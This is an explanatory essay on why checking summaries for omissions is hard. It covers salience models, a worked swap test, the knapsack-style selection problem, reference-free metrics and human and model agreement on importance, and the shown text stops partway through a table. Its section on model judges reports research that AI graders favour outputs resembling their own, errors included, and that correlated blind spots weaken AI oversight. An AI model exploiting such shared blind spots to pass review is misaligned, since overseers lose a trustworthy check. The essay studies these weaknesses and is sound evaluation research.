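# How hard it is to check a summary for omissions

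## What counts as an omission in a summary?

A summary is a short text that gives the important content of a longer one, its source. The source may be a single document, such as a court judgment, or a set of documents, such as the notes that doctors and nurses write during a patient's hospital stay. People used to write nearly all summaries, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of them, often for readers who will never open the source. A summary contains an addition error if it makes a statement that the source does not support or that changes what the source says. Most researchers who study language models call this a hallucination. A summary contains an omission error, which is harder to find, if it leaves out something that mattered, even if every sentence in it is true.

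An omission is also harder to define. In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) described summarising as reducing a source by selecting or generalising what is important in it, so summarising consists largely of leaving things out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same 5,000 admissions. The content of 5.9% of the sentences appeared directly in the summary, and another 30.5% supported something in it. The remaining sentences, nearly two thirds, did neither. Many of them were probably routine lines that nobody would want in a summary, such as "All other systems reviewed and are negative". Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, a 2026 blog post on language generation, adds that unimportant content can make a text less useful. A definition of omission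 therefore has to distinguish content that the summary should have included from content that it was right to leave out.

### The swap test

The salience of a content unit, a statement of at most a clause, is how much it deserves a place in a summary, given the summary's purpose, reader and length. In *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, Peyrard (2018) proposed a formula for something close to salience. A unit's importance is proportional to *d*^α / *k*^β, where *d* is its prominence in the source, *k* is how well the reader already knows it, and α and β set how much each factor counts. With both exponents at 1, if two facts are equally prominent, the one the reader knows twice as well is half as important. Two people with different backgrounds can therefore need different summaries of the same source.

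The swap test uses salience to judge whether leaving out a particular unit was an error. It replaces a unit in the summary with a missing one, keeping the length fixed. If the total salience rises, leaving out the missing unit was an omission error. If no swap raises the total, the unit's absence is a normal result of keeping the summary short. The idea has a precedent in Nenkova and Passonneau's 2004 paper *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, which sorted content units into tiers by how many human writers had included them, and held that no unit should appear in a summary while one from a higher tier is missing.

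The test can be applied to a hypothetical incident report from an industrial plant. The report contains five facts, each of which takes ten words to state, and the plant's manager wants a 30-word summary.

| Fact | Content | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| A | A pump failed | 5 |
| B | The backup started | 3 |
| C | Two workers were hurt | 5 |
| D | An inspection was postponed | 1 |
| E | The cause is unknown | 4 |

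Every sentence in a summary made of A, B and D is true, so a checker who compares each one with the report will find nothing wrong. But the summary's salience totals 9, and replacing D with C would raise that to 13, so leaving out the injured workers was an error. Leaving out E was also an error, since replacing D with E would raise the total to 12. The best 30-word summary consists of A, C and E, which total 14. It leaves out B, but putting B in place of E would lower the total to 13, and putting it in place of A or C would lower it to 12. Leaving out B is therefore not an error, even though the manager never learns that the backup started.

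Whether leaving out B counts as an omission depends on the summary's length. A 40-word summary has room for B and should include it. A 20-word summary can leave out even E without fault. At ten words, A and C are equally good choices, and a summary that includes only one of them is not at fault. A checker therefore cannot simply compare a summary with one ideal version and count the differences.

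Units in real sources, unlike those in the table, differ in length, and some depend on others for their meaning. For example, "the backup started" tells a reader little unless the summary also mentions the failed pump. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledged that their rule ignores this kind of dependence. Real sources also come without salience scores, which causes most of the difficulty for the checker.

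Some published definitions don't account for length. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model give each source sentence two labels, one for whether it was important enough to keep and one for whether the summary covered it. They counted every important, uncovered sentence as a true omission. In one of their datasets, of hospital discharge summaries, the average source had about 359 sentences and the average summary about 36. They counted 61% of the source sentences as omissions, or roughly 220 per document. Hospital notes are repetitive, and one summary sentence can cover several source sentences, so covering all 220 could take fewer than 220 sentences. Still, a writer limited to 36 sentences could hardly have covered them all, and many of them probably wouldn't count as omissions under the swap test.

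### Items that the purpose requires

If the stated purpose of a summary requires an item, leaving it out is an omission error regardless of the swap test. Sparck Jones allowed for such items when she wrote that importance covers what is essential "as well as what is salient". Suppose the 30 words about the pump go to a safety regulator whose rules require the status of every inspection. D must then be included, even though it has a salience of 1 and including it in place of E lowers the total from 14 to 11.

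It is fair to object that D's salience for a regulator was never 1, but the separate rule has a practical advantage. A checker with a list of required items can tick them off without weighing their importance. Sparck Jones gave the example of a service that summarises book reviews for librarians deciding what to buy. It is easy to check whether each summary includes the administrative details it should, but finding out whether the summaries lead librarians to the same purchases as the full reviews would might take quite a large study.

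### Three decisions for the checker

Someone checking a summary for omissions must decide what in the source is salient, then whether the summary expresses it, and finally whether any gap is serious.

The hardest part of checking a summary for omissions is deciding what in the source is salient. The checker has to go through the whole source and repeat much of the summary writer's work, and competent people disagree about what is salient.

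Whether a summary expresses a given fact is a narrower question that researchers can study separately. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) did so in *COVERAGE-TRACE* with a detector that starts from a fact someone has already named, leaving the choice of facts outside the method's scope. Even this question can be hard to answer, because a summary may paraphrase a fact, give half of it, or state it somewhere unexpected. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,791 facts in a set of clinical notes and found 574 of them in more than one place, so a fact missing under one heading may appear under another.

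How serious an omission is depends on what happens to a reader who relies on the summary. In the incident report, a writer who chose A, B and D was wrong to leave out C and E. A manager who isn't told that the cause is unknown will probably hear it at the next meeting, but one who isn't told that two people are hurt may fail to send help. Medical researchers make similar distinctions. Fox and colleagues graded missing facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) reserved "critical" for information essential to clinical decisions or to an overall understanding of the patient's situation.

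Checking a summary for addition errors differs from checking it for omissions because it starts from a sentence on the page. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) includes comments from doctors who tried out an AI tool for summarising patients' charts. One doctor noticed that a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as moderate where the cardiology note had "severe". A checker can query the word "moderate" and check it against the cardiology note. Another doctor complained that a summary did not mention a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes recorded it. Unless something else in that summary hinted at a transplant, a checker who read only the summary had no reason to look for the assessment, because an omission leaves "no output span to inspect",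 as Karkehabadi and colleagues put it.

Researchers have mostly studied errors that are visible in the text, such as hallucinations, rather than omissions. Reiter searched the papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission".

### How researchers measure agreement and detection

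Because salience is a matter of judgement, studies of omissions usually report how well their human judges agreed. A raw percentage flatters them. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10% of items as omissions, quite independently. By luck alone they will both pass 81% of the items and both flag 1%, and so agree on 82%. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The commonest, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

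which makes 0 the level of chance and 1 perfect agreement. If the two reviewers in fact agree on 91% of items, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The correction is large in practice too. When Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to label the same 300 sentences as directly stated in a summary, indirectly reflected in it or absent from it, the two chose the same label for 81% of them, and kappa was 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and copes with more than two annotators.

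Automatic detectors need other measures because most give each summary a score for how likely it is to have a fault. One such measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty summary above a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two faulty summaries score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a faulty summary with a sound one, and the detector ranks three of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

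Paired discrimination is similar but compares two versions of the same summary. The experimenter removes one fact from a sound summary and asks a model judge (a language model that grades texts) to score both versions. The measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed version gets the lower score, with ties counting as half. If a judge scores the flawed version lower in five pairs out of ten, ties in four and scores it higher in one, the result is 0.7. Chance is again 0.5. Fox and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on ability, since a checker in practice has only one summary and no complete version to compare it with.

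A checker's false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that it flags. A detection rate means little without it, because a checker that flags every summary catches every omission. Fox and colleagues set 10% as the highest false-alarm rate for a usable clinical checker.

### How common omissions are

Two recent studies of medical summaries counted both omissions and hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues asked ten physicians to comment on a chart-summary tool built on GPT-4, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.64). The comments on 147 summaries included 46 complaints of missing information and five of hallucinated or erroneous information. These are counts of comments, so the number of summaries with gaps may differ. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and 27 comments concerned such technical limits, so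 some of the missing facts may have been in notes that the model never received. The count of omissions may also be too low, because the physicians could report only the gaps they noticed. The one comment that the reviewers classed as bias was also about a condition missing from the summary.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) checked summaries more systematically in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They had GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 emergency visits, cutting a typical note from about 800 words to 235. Two trainee emergency doctors reviewed every summary section by section and found omissions in 47%, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. Hallucinations and inaccuracies are both addition errors, so omissions and additions were about equally common, whereas the ratio in the San Diego comments was nine to one. The hallucination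 figure is somewhat inflated, though, because in 15 instances the model filled in words that had been blanked out to protect the patient's identity.

Few of the omissions were dangerous. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, they averaged 0.67. Two scored 4, the grade for possible permanent harm. One summary left out the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

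Models newer than GPT-4 still leave things out of summaries. In a ten-week hospital trial that TechTarget reported, physicians reviewed 100 AI summaries and noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, summarise 25 hospital stays, then showed two clinicians the ten most likely omissions that their detector had found in each summary. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The clinicians were shown no decoys, so we don't know how readily they would have agreed to any plausible suggestion.

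The number of omissions counted also depends on the reviewer. Williams and colleagues defined an omission as information that the reviewer "deemed relevant for inclusion" but did not find in the summary. Before resolving their disagreements, the reviewers agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. Williams and colleagues attributed the lower agreement on omissions to the task being subjective, since what belongs in a summary may depend on the discharging doctor's preferences.

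## Why does the checker need the writer's judgement?

The claim that a checker has to repeat much of the writer's work rests on an argument in five steps.

1. To show that the source supports a sentence in the summary, a checker needs one passage. The sentence supplies the words to search for.
2. To show that the summary has an omission error, a checker needs one missing item and an estimate of its salience, high enough to displace something that the summary includes.
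3. To show that the summary has no omission error, a checker has to survey the whole source, because any sentence in it could hold the missing item.
4. For each item in that survey, the checker has to decide how salient it is compared with the rest of the source.
5. The writer made these decisions about the same items when choosing what to include. A checker who can vouch for the summary has therefore repeated most of the writer's selection.

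Showing that a summary omits nothing is different from showing that it omits something. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes the same gap in methods for checking the reasoning of language models. A check for correctness confirms that every proposed answer is correct, while a check for completeness confirms that no correct answer is missing. Putting 2 into the equation *x*² = 4 proves that 2 is a solution, but it doesn't show that −2 is one too. An algebra program can prove that the list of solutions is complete because a formal rule defines what a solution is. Someone checking a summary can read the whole source, but no formal rule defines which facts matter.

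In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice wrong and missing entries when they review lists. They took lists of all the words that satisfied a simple spelling rule, then either added a wrong word or removed a correct one. The models flagged lists with a wrong word 30 percentage points more often than clean lists. They flagged lists with a missing word only 9 points more often, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues describe discovering a missing entry as "the authoring problem itself".

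These models worked without step-by-step reasoning. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write such lists itself, reasoning raised its accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.98 because the model could apply the rule to each word in turn. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing tests for computer programs, which has no simple rule to apply. It helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal and GPT-5.1 not at all. Choosing what belongs in a summary is closer to writing tests, since nobody can write down a rule for what is important as they can for spelling.

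### Counting the judgements

Suppose a source has 600 sentences of equal length, and each of the 10 sentences in the summary restates one of them. Checking the summary for addition errors takes 10 judgements, one for each summary sentence. A writer who considers everything before choosing judges how salient each of the 600 source sentences is. A checker who wants to rule out omissions makes the same 600 judgements, then 10 more to decide whether the summary covers each of the 10 most salient sentences. The total is 610, or 61 times as many as the check for additions.

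The count exaggerates the difference in effort. Many sentences in a long source are routine and take a moment to dismiss, while finding the passage behind a summary sentence can take minutes. But the writer can dismiss routine sentences just as quickly, so this doesn't make the checker's job any easier than the writer's.

The checker also can't decide on first reading whether each sentence belongs in the summary. In Lin and colleagues' definitions, coverage depends on a sentence and a summary, but salience is the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content, given the entire record. A slightly low potassium reading on page 2 may look trivial until the checker reads about a dangerous heart rhythm on page 40.

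### The selection problem

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let the source consist of *n* content units. Unit *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which is its salience, and a length *lᵢ*, and the summary can be at most *L* words long. The writer chooses the set of units *S* that makes the total weight

Σ *wᵢ* (for all *i* in *S*)

as large as possible, while keeping the total length

Σ *lᵢ* (for all *i* in *S*) ≤ *L*.

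The five facts in the incident report were a small case of this problem, with every length equal to ten words.

If someone has already set the weights, scoring a summary takes only addition. Finding the best summary is also easy when all the units have the same length, since the writer just takes the heaviest ones that fit. It gets harder when lengths differ. McDonald (2007), in *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization*, gives an example with a length limit of 5:

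| Unit | Weight | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

A writer who starts with the heaviest unit takes A, has no room for anything else and ends with a total of 3. The best choice is B and C, which total 4. The swap test misses this mistake if the checker tries only one-for-one swaps, because replacing A with either B or C lowers the total. When units differ in length, the checker has to consider replacing one unit with several.

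McDonald proved that selecting content in this way is NP-hard in general. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to verify. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof covers a version of the problem that also subtracts a penalty for each pair of selected units that repeat each other. Without the penalties, the task is the same as filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items, which is called the knapsack problem and is also NP-hard.

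In principle the checker faces this search too. The checker can add up the weights to get a summary's total, but in the worst case, proving that no other selection has a higher total is no easier than finding the best selection.

In practice the search is rarely an obstacle, because summaries are short. McDonald points out that a standard method solves the knapsack version in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of units times the length limit. For 600 units and a limit of 250 words, that is about 150,000 steps, which is very little for a computer. Gillick and Favre (2009), in *A Scalable Global Model for Summarization*, used a version that handles repetition by crediting each concept only once. This version is also NP-hard, and there are about 2.6 billion ways to choose four sentences from 500, yet a free program on a desktop computer found the best choice within seconds.

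Setting the weights was much harder. McDonald called the scores for relevance and repetition "completely arbitrary" and left them to experts in each subject. Gillick and Favre described the choice of concepts and weights as "both important and difficult". They used pairs of adjacent words as their concepts and weighted each pair by the number of news articles it appeared in. This count was a sensible but weak guide. In one collection of news topics, only 3% of the pairs that appeared in a single article also appeared in the summaries people had written, compared with 39% of the pairs that appeared in six articles.

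The two studies also suggest that better weights help more than a better search. McDonald compared an exact search with an approximate one on 100-word summaries. The exact search recovered 34.6% of the words in human summaries and the approximate one 34.8%, so finding the true optimum brought no benefit. Gillick and Favre ran their system and McDonald's on the same 48 news topics, with an exact search for both. On a manual score for content, theirs got 0.345 and McDonald's 0.295. Since both searches were exact, the difference came from how the two systems valued content and repetition. A crude search can still make summaries worse. When Gillick and Favre added sentences greedily, one at a time, their results on an automatic measure fell by 10%. But a computer can do the exact search for both the writer and the checker, so the difficulty they share is in reading the source and setting the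 weights.

### Metrics that work without a reference

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to automate checking. Most older automatic metrics compare a candidate summary with a reference summary a person wrote. A reference-free metric uses only the source and the candidate, so any judgement about what matters has to come from the metric itself.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argued that such a metric amounts to one text generator judging another. A reference-free metric *M* takes a source *x* and a text *y* and returns a score, *M*(*x*, *y*). A text generator also assigns scores to possible outputs for a given input, then searches for an output with a high score. Anyone who has the metric can therefore turn it into a writer by searching for

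*ŷ* = argmax *M*(*x*, *y*),

the text *ŷ* that scores highest for that source. A reference-based metric does not allow this, because it also needs the human reference, which a system does not have when it writes.

Deutsch and colleagues tried the conversion on three metrics. QuestEval, which scores summaries, generates questions from the source and from the summary, then counts how many it can answer correctly from the other text. It weights each source question by the predicted chance that a human summary would contain the answer, and these weights are an explicit model of salience. To generate a summary with QuestEval, they added source sentences one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised the score most. The other two metrics, Prism-src and COMET-QE, score translations. Prism-src does this with a translation model, so they had that model translate. For COMET-QE, they had a separate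 system propose translations and kept the one that scored highest.

These searches produced the highest-scoring texts in every data set. On German-to-English translation, the COMET-QE score reached 0.478, against 0.347 for the best competing system. But the texts were often mediocre. Reference-based metrics generally rated them average or worse, and in one of the two collections of summaries, those that maximised QuestEval were among the worst. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat, and Prism-src gave a better score to a translation in which he has "only one powerful cat" than to the correct human one.

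The metrics also gave higher scores to systems that resembled their own models. Deutsch and colleagues used the text that each search had found in place of a human reference, then scored other systems by their similarity to it. These similarity scores correlated with the metrics' scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval, where 1 is a perfect match. A system that chose better content than the metric's own model would thus lose points for being different. Nearly all the summarisation systems they examined scored higher on QuestEval than the human summaries did.

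Deutsch and colleagues advised using reference-free metrics to diagnose how a system behaves but not to measure progress, and spending the money on human references instead. Their evidence is limited because they did not have human judges rate the texts their searches produced, and relied on reference-based metrics to show that the texts were poor. Agrawal and colleagues had looked for bias in Prism-src in 2021 and found no sign that it ranked systems too highly for resembling its own output. Deutsch and colleagues replied that the correlations do show a bias, even if it had not distorted those rankings.

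Some metrics include an explicit step for selecting important content, as a summary's writer must. Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020) introduced one in *SUPERT*. It picks out salient sentences from the source as a stand-in reference, then measures how close the candidate summary is to them in meaning. They tested it on 92 news topics of ten articles each, for which people had scored the content of more than 50 machine summaries per topic. Taking the first 10 or 15 sentences of each article worked best, ahead of several methods of finding the most central sentences. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.49 on one set of topics and 0.45 on the other. With ten sentences chosen at random from each article, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.20, so how well the metric checked content depended on how well it selected it. Simple word overlap with human references did much better than any of these methods,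 with correlations of 0.75 and 0.81.

Taking the opening sentences works for news because reporters put the main points first. The articles averaged 24 sentences, so a fact that appeared only near the end would usually be absent from the stand-in reference, and omitting it would not lower a summary's score. *UMSE* (2023) describes a later metric that weighted the selected sentences by how central they were, with the aim of improving the comparison. Gao and colleagues also used SUPERT as the reward for training a summariser, so the summariser learned to choose the content that the checker favoured. Its summaries scored up to 17% higher on a measure of overlap with human summaries than those of the same summariser trained with an earlier metric.

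The models in both studies are long out of date, but the issue remains. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, class both stand-in references and today's model judges as "peer evaluation", in which one text generator assesses another. They also report that Agrawal and colleagues found a translation model can correctly rank other models that translate better than it does. This counts against a strict reading of Deutsch and colleagues, since a judge need not be the better writer. The finding is less reassuring for someone checking a single summary. A ranking of systems averages over many texts, so individual mistakes can cancel out, but if a judge overlooks a missing allergy in one patient's summary, there are no other texts to offset the mistake.

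Newer model judges also tend to choose machine text over human text. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small language models choose between a human and a machine summary of the same article, both about 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human one. Eight of the nine favoured the machine summary more strongly when its wording overlapped less with the human summary. It is hard to tell how much of this is bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues could assume that the human texts were better, but that assumption is less safe now.

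### What the checker can skip

The checker's most useful advantage over the writer is being able to stop at the first important omission. Suppose the checker reads the 600 sentences in random order and recognises an important missing fact on sight. If the summary has *m* omissions, each stated in one source sentence, the first will turn up after (600 + 1) / (*m* + 1) sentences on average. That is about 300 sentences for one omission and 100 for five, so a bad summary can be fairly quick to reject. Confirming that a summary has no important omissions takes all 600 sentences. If there is one omission, a checker who stops after 60 sentences has a 10% chance of having found it.

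The checker can also settle for a summary that is good enough. It may be enough to ask whether leaving out each fact could harm the reader, rather than rank everything in the source. For the incident report, the checker would need to notice the two injured workers, but not decide whether the unknown cause matters more than the backup pump. This is easier than ranking, but the checker still has to read the whole source, because a dangerous omission could come from any part of it.

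The checker also writes no prose. This saved considerable effort when people wrote summaries by hand, but it saves less now that a language model can produce fluent sentences in seconds.

Checking can also be harder than writing. Suppose the writer of the incident report thinks the injuries are trivial and gives them a weight of 1. A checker with the same weights can apply the swap test perfectly and still find nothing wrong. This kind of check can catch an omission only if the checker values some of the content differently from the writer.

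The more the checker's blind spots overlap with the writer's, the fewer omissions the checker catches. Suppose each would overlook 10% of the critical facts. If their lapses are independent, only 1% of the facts get past both. If they always overlook the same facts, all 10% get past both, and the check catches no omissions. If their lapses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the check catches fewer than half of the omissions.

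Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this kind of similarity affects model judges. They had nine language models mark other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers matched theirs more often, including the wrong answers, on a multiple-choice version of the test. The average correlation was 0.84. Some of that is legitimate, since accurate models tend to agree with each other, but controlling for accuracy still left each judge with a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice test, the smaller model had scored 41% and Llama 51%.

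Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The study used questions with right answers, so it doesn't show directly that models leave the same facts out of summaries. But it suggests that having a different company's model check a summary may not make the check independent.

A useful checker has to judge what the reader needs at least as well as the writer did in the places where the writer went wrong. Valuing content differently from the writer is not enough. A checker who treats every routine test result as important will constantly disagree with the writer, and most of the complaints will be wrong.

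In a limited sense, checking a summary for omissions is nearly as hard as writing it. To approve a summary with good reason, a checker has to read as much as the writer and have a comparable sense of what matters, although the checker can sort points roughly by importance instead of ranking them all. Rejecting a summary can take far less reading and judgement. The checker also doesn't need to write well. A nurse who would struggle to write a discharge summary may see at once that the patient's allergy is missing.

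The comparison also assumes that nobody has selected the important facts in advance. If someone has, the checker only needs to look for each one in the summary. Fox and colleagues found that language models detected more omissions in clinical notes when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. But someone still has to make the same decision as the writer about which of the listed facts the note should include.

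## Do people and models agree on what matters in a source?

Someone who complains that a summary left out an important fact assumes that its importance isn't just a matter of taste. If competent readers of a source pick out much the same content, a checker's view of what matters can be right or wrong. Otherwise, many of the checker's complaints are preferences, and an equally good checker would make different ones.

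### Early studies of sentence selection

The oldest evidence comes from people choosing sentences to represent a whole article. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared people's choices with those of early computer programs based on word frequency. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) gives the figures. Six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 sentences per article, or 8% of the 20. They agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

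The 8% figure overstates how much the judges disagreed, because it counts only unanimous choices. If each of the other five judges had an independent 60% chance of repeating a given choice, all five would repeat it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Two judges could therefore have shared as many as 60% of their sentences. The count also required an exact match, so judges who chose different sentences making the same point were counted as disagreeing.

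The 55% is harder to explain by differences in interests or knowledge, since these change little when a person returns to the same article. Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. However, Rath and colleagues reported that people's choices varied less than chance would predict, but considerably more than the programs' choices did. The programs chose nearly the same sentences as each other, and these had very little in common with the sentences people chose.

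People who chose whole paragraphs didn't agree well either. In *Automatic Text Structuring and Summarization* (1997), Salton, Singhal and colleagues remarked that two people's summaries of the same article were "surprisingly dissimilar". *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction*, a 1997 workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Mitra, Singhal and Buckley), describes an experiment of this kind. For each of 50 encyclopedia articles, two people marked the most important fifth of the paragraphs, with a minimum of five. On average, one person's selection contained 46% of the other's. That is not far above the average of about 31% for a random selection that always included the opening paragraph, which overlapped with the more similar of the two human selections by 39% and with the other by 22%.

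Mitra and colleagues thought their readers disagreed because of how they cut their selections to the required length. The readers first marked every paragraph that seemed important, then dropped some, and the choice of what to drop was often difficult and somewhat arbitrary. This fits a finding by Jing and colleagues, described by Passonneau and Nenkova, that people agreed well on very short summaries but less well when the same people had to produce longer ones.

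### Fifty summaries of one news report

Counting shared sentences can miss agreement about content, so van Halteren and Teufel's *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003) compared summaries that people had written in their own words. The source was a BBC report of about 600 words on the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Forty students and ten researchers each summarised it in about 100 words.

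Van Halteren and Teufel broke the summaries into content units they called factoids. The sentence "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five factoids: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. They split a piece of information only if some summary gave part of it without the rest. Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, and the whole collection contained 256.

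| Share of writers who included them | Factoids | What the extra factoids add |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | Fortuyn was murdered |
| At least 90% | 5 | He was a politician, and the killer shot him |
| At least 75% | 11 | The coming election, earlier threats, an arrest |
| At least 50% | 19 | The place, his campaign on immigration, the shocked reactions |
| At least 30% | 45 | Enough further detail to fill 104 words |

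The other 211 factoids each appeared in fewer than 15 of the 50 summaries, and the total number of factoids was still rising as the collection grew. This long tail is typical, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes it in other collections, where a few content units appear in every summary and a very large number appear in only one.

Even modest disagreement can produce a long tail of rare factoids. Suppose 50 writers all include the same 38 factoids, and each adds two that nobody else includes. The collection then contains 138 factoids, 100 of which appear in only one summary, yet any two summaries are 95% the same. The real writers agreed much less than that, but the shares in the table imply that the average summary included at least 21 of the 45 most common factoids.

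Some of the rare factoids also have little to do with what writers thought was important. Eighty-seven of the factoids weren't in the BBC report, because writers had added things they knew or had misread it. One false factoid was that the police arrested the suspect at the scene. Other rare factoids were more specific versions of common ones. Twenty-six writers mentioned that Fortuyn campaigned on immigration, 23 that he was against it, and nine that he wanted to close the borders. Most of these writers agreed that the topic mattered but differed over how much detail it deserved.

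Van Halteren and Teufel also looked for groups of writers who had summarised the report from a shared point of view, and found only a few small ones. Inexperience may explain some of the variation, since the ten researchers were more consistent than the students, who were writing in a second language. The experiment covered only one text.

People can agree closely on which facts a summary contains even when they disagree on which facts it should contain. Working separately, the two investigators each found about 96% of the factoids in their final agreed version. Their 2004 follow-up, *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, again found this marking highly reproducible on a second collection of summaries.

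### How the reader's knowledge changes importance

In full, Peyrard's formula combines a content unit's prominence in the source, *d*, with how well the reader already knows it, *k*, to give shares of importance that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = (1 / *C*) × *dᵢ*^α / *kᵢ*^β,

where *C* is the sum of *d*^α / *k*^β over all the units. Peyrard derived the formula from four requirements. Of two equally prominent units, the less familiar one must be more important. Of two equally familiar units, the more prominent one must be. The two effects must add up on a logarithmic scale, and the shares must total 1. A summary scores best when it divides its content among the units in these proportions. The score works out as the summary's relevance to the source plus its informativeness for the reader, weighted by α and β, minus its redundancy.

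Under the formula, sensible people can disagree for two reasons, the first being that they have different readers in mind. For example, three facts from the Fortuyn report may differ in importance for a Dutch reader who has followed the election campaign and a foreign reader who is equally unfamiliar with all three. The values of *d* and *k* in this example are invented, and both exponents are set to 1.

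| Fact | *d* | *k*, Dutch reader | Importance | *k*, foreign reader | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shot Fortuyn dead | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| He campaigned on immigration | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| The motive is unknown | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.2 |

If a summary has room for only two facts, it should include the campaign for a foreign reader and the unknown motive for a Dutch reader. A checker who has one of these readers in mind will find an omission in a summary that is perfect for the other.

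People with identical knowledge can also disagree, if several units are almost equally important. Peyrard measures this with entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

If four facts have a share of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four facts, and any choice among them is equally good. If one fact has a share of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, and the first fact is the clear choice. A source with high entropy has many equally good summaries, as Resnick suspected of the *Scientific American* articles.

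The theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe *k* directly. A follow-up, *KLearn* (2020), proposes inferring it from the choices of human summarisers and annotators. A checker would therefore need a sample of people's choices before using the formula to work out what else those people would find important.

### What language models treat as important

Language models are more consistent than people about what they include. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, inferred what models treat as salient from what they keep when space runs short. They worked in four steps:

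1. Each model summarised every document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read a sample of the summaries and wrote questions that most documents of the same type should answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. After merging duplicates, the researchers had between 10 and 21 questions for each type of document.
3. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims.
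4. Another program tested whether each summary supported each claim. If an answer consisted of six claims and the summary supported three, the question scored 0.5.

If a question still scores well in the ten-word summaries, the model treats it as highly salient. The researchers tested 13 models on 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. They chose these texts partly because the models' training data was unlikely to include many summaries of them.

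The models had clear priorities. When they summarised trials, they included the focus of the study and the condition it treated even in ten-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Each model also included similar claims across runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 on the trials and 0.75 on the other texts. The salience scores for whole questions were even more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. Models from different companies had broadly similar priorities, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more than unrelated ones.

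To see whether these priorities matched people's, Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts, including three physicians for the trials, to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They also gave the models the same task. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings.

| Type of text | One expert with another | Models' summaries with experts | Models' ratings with experts |
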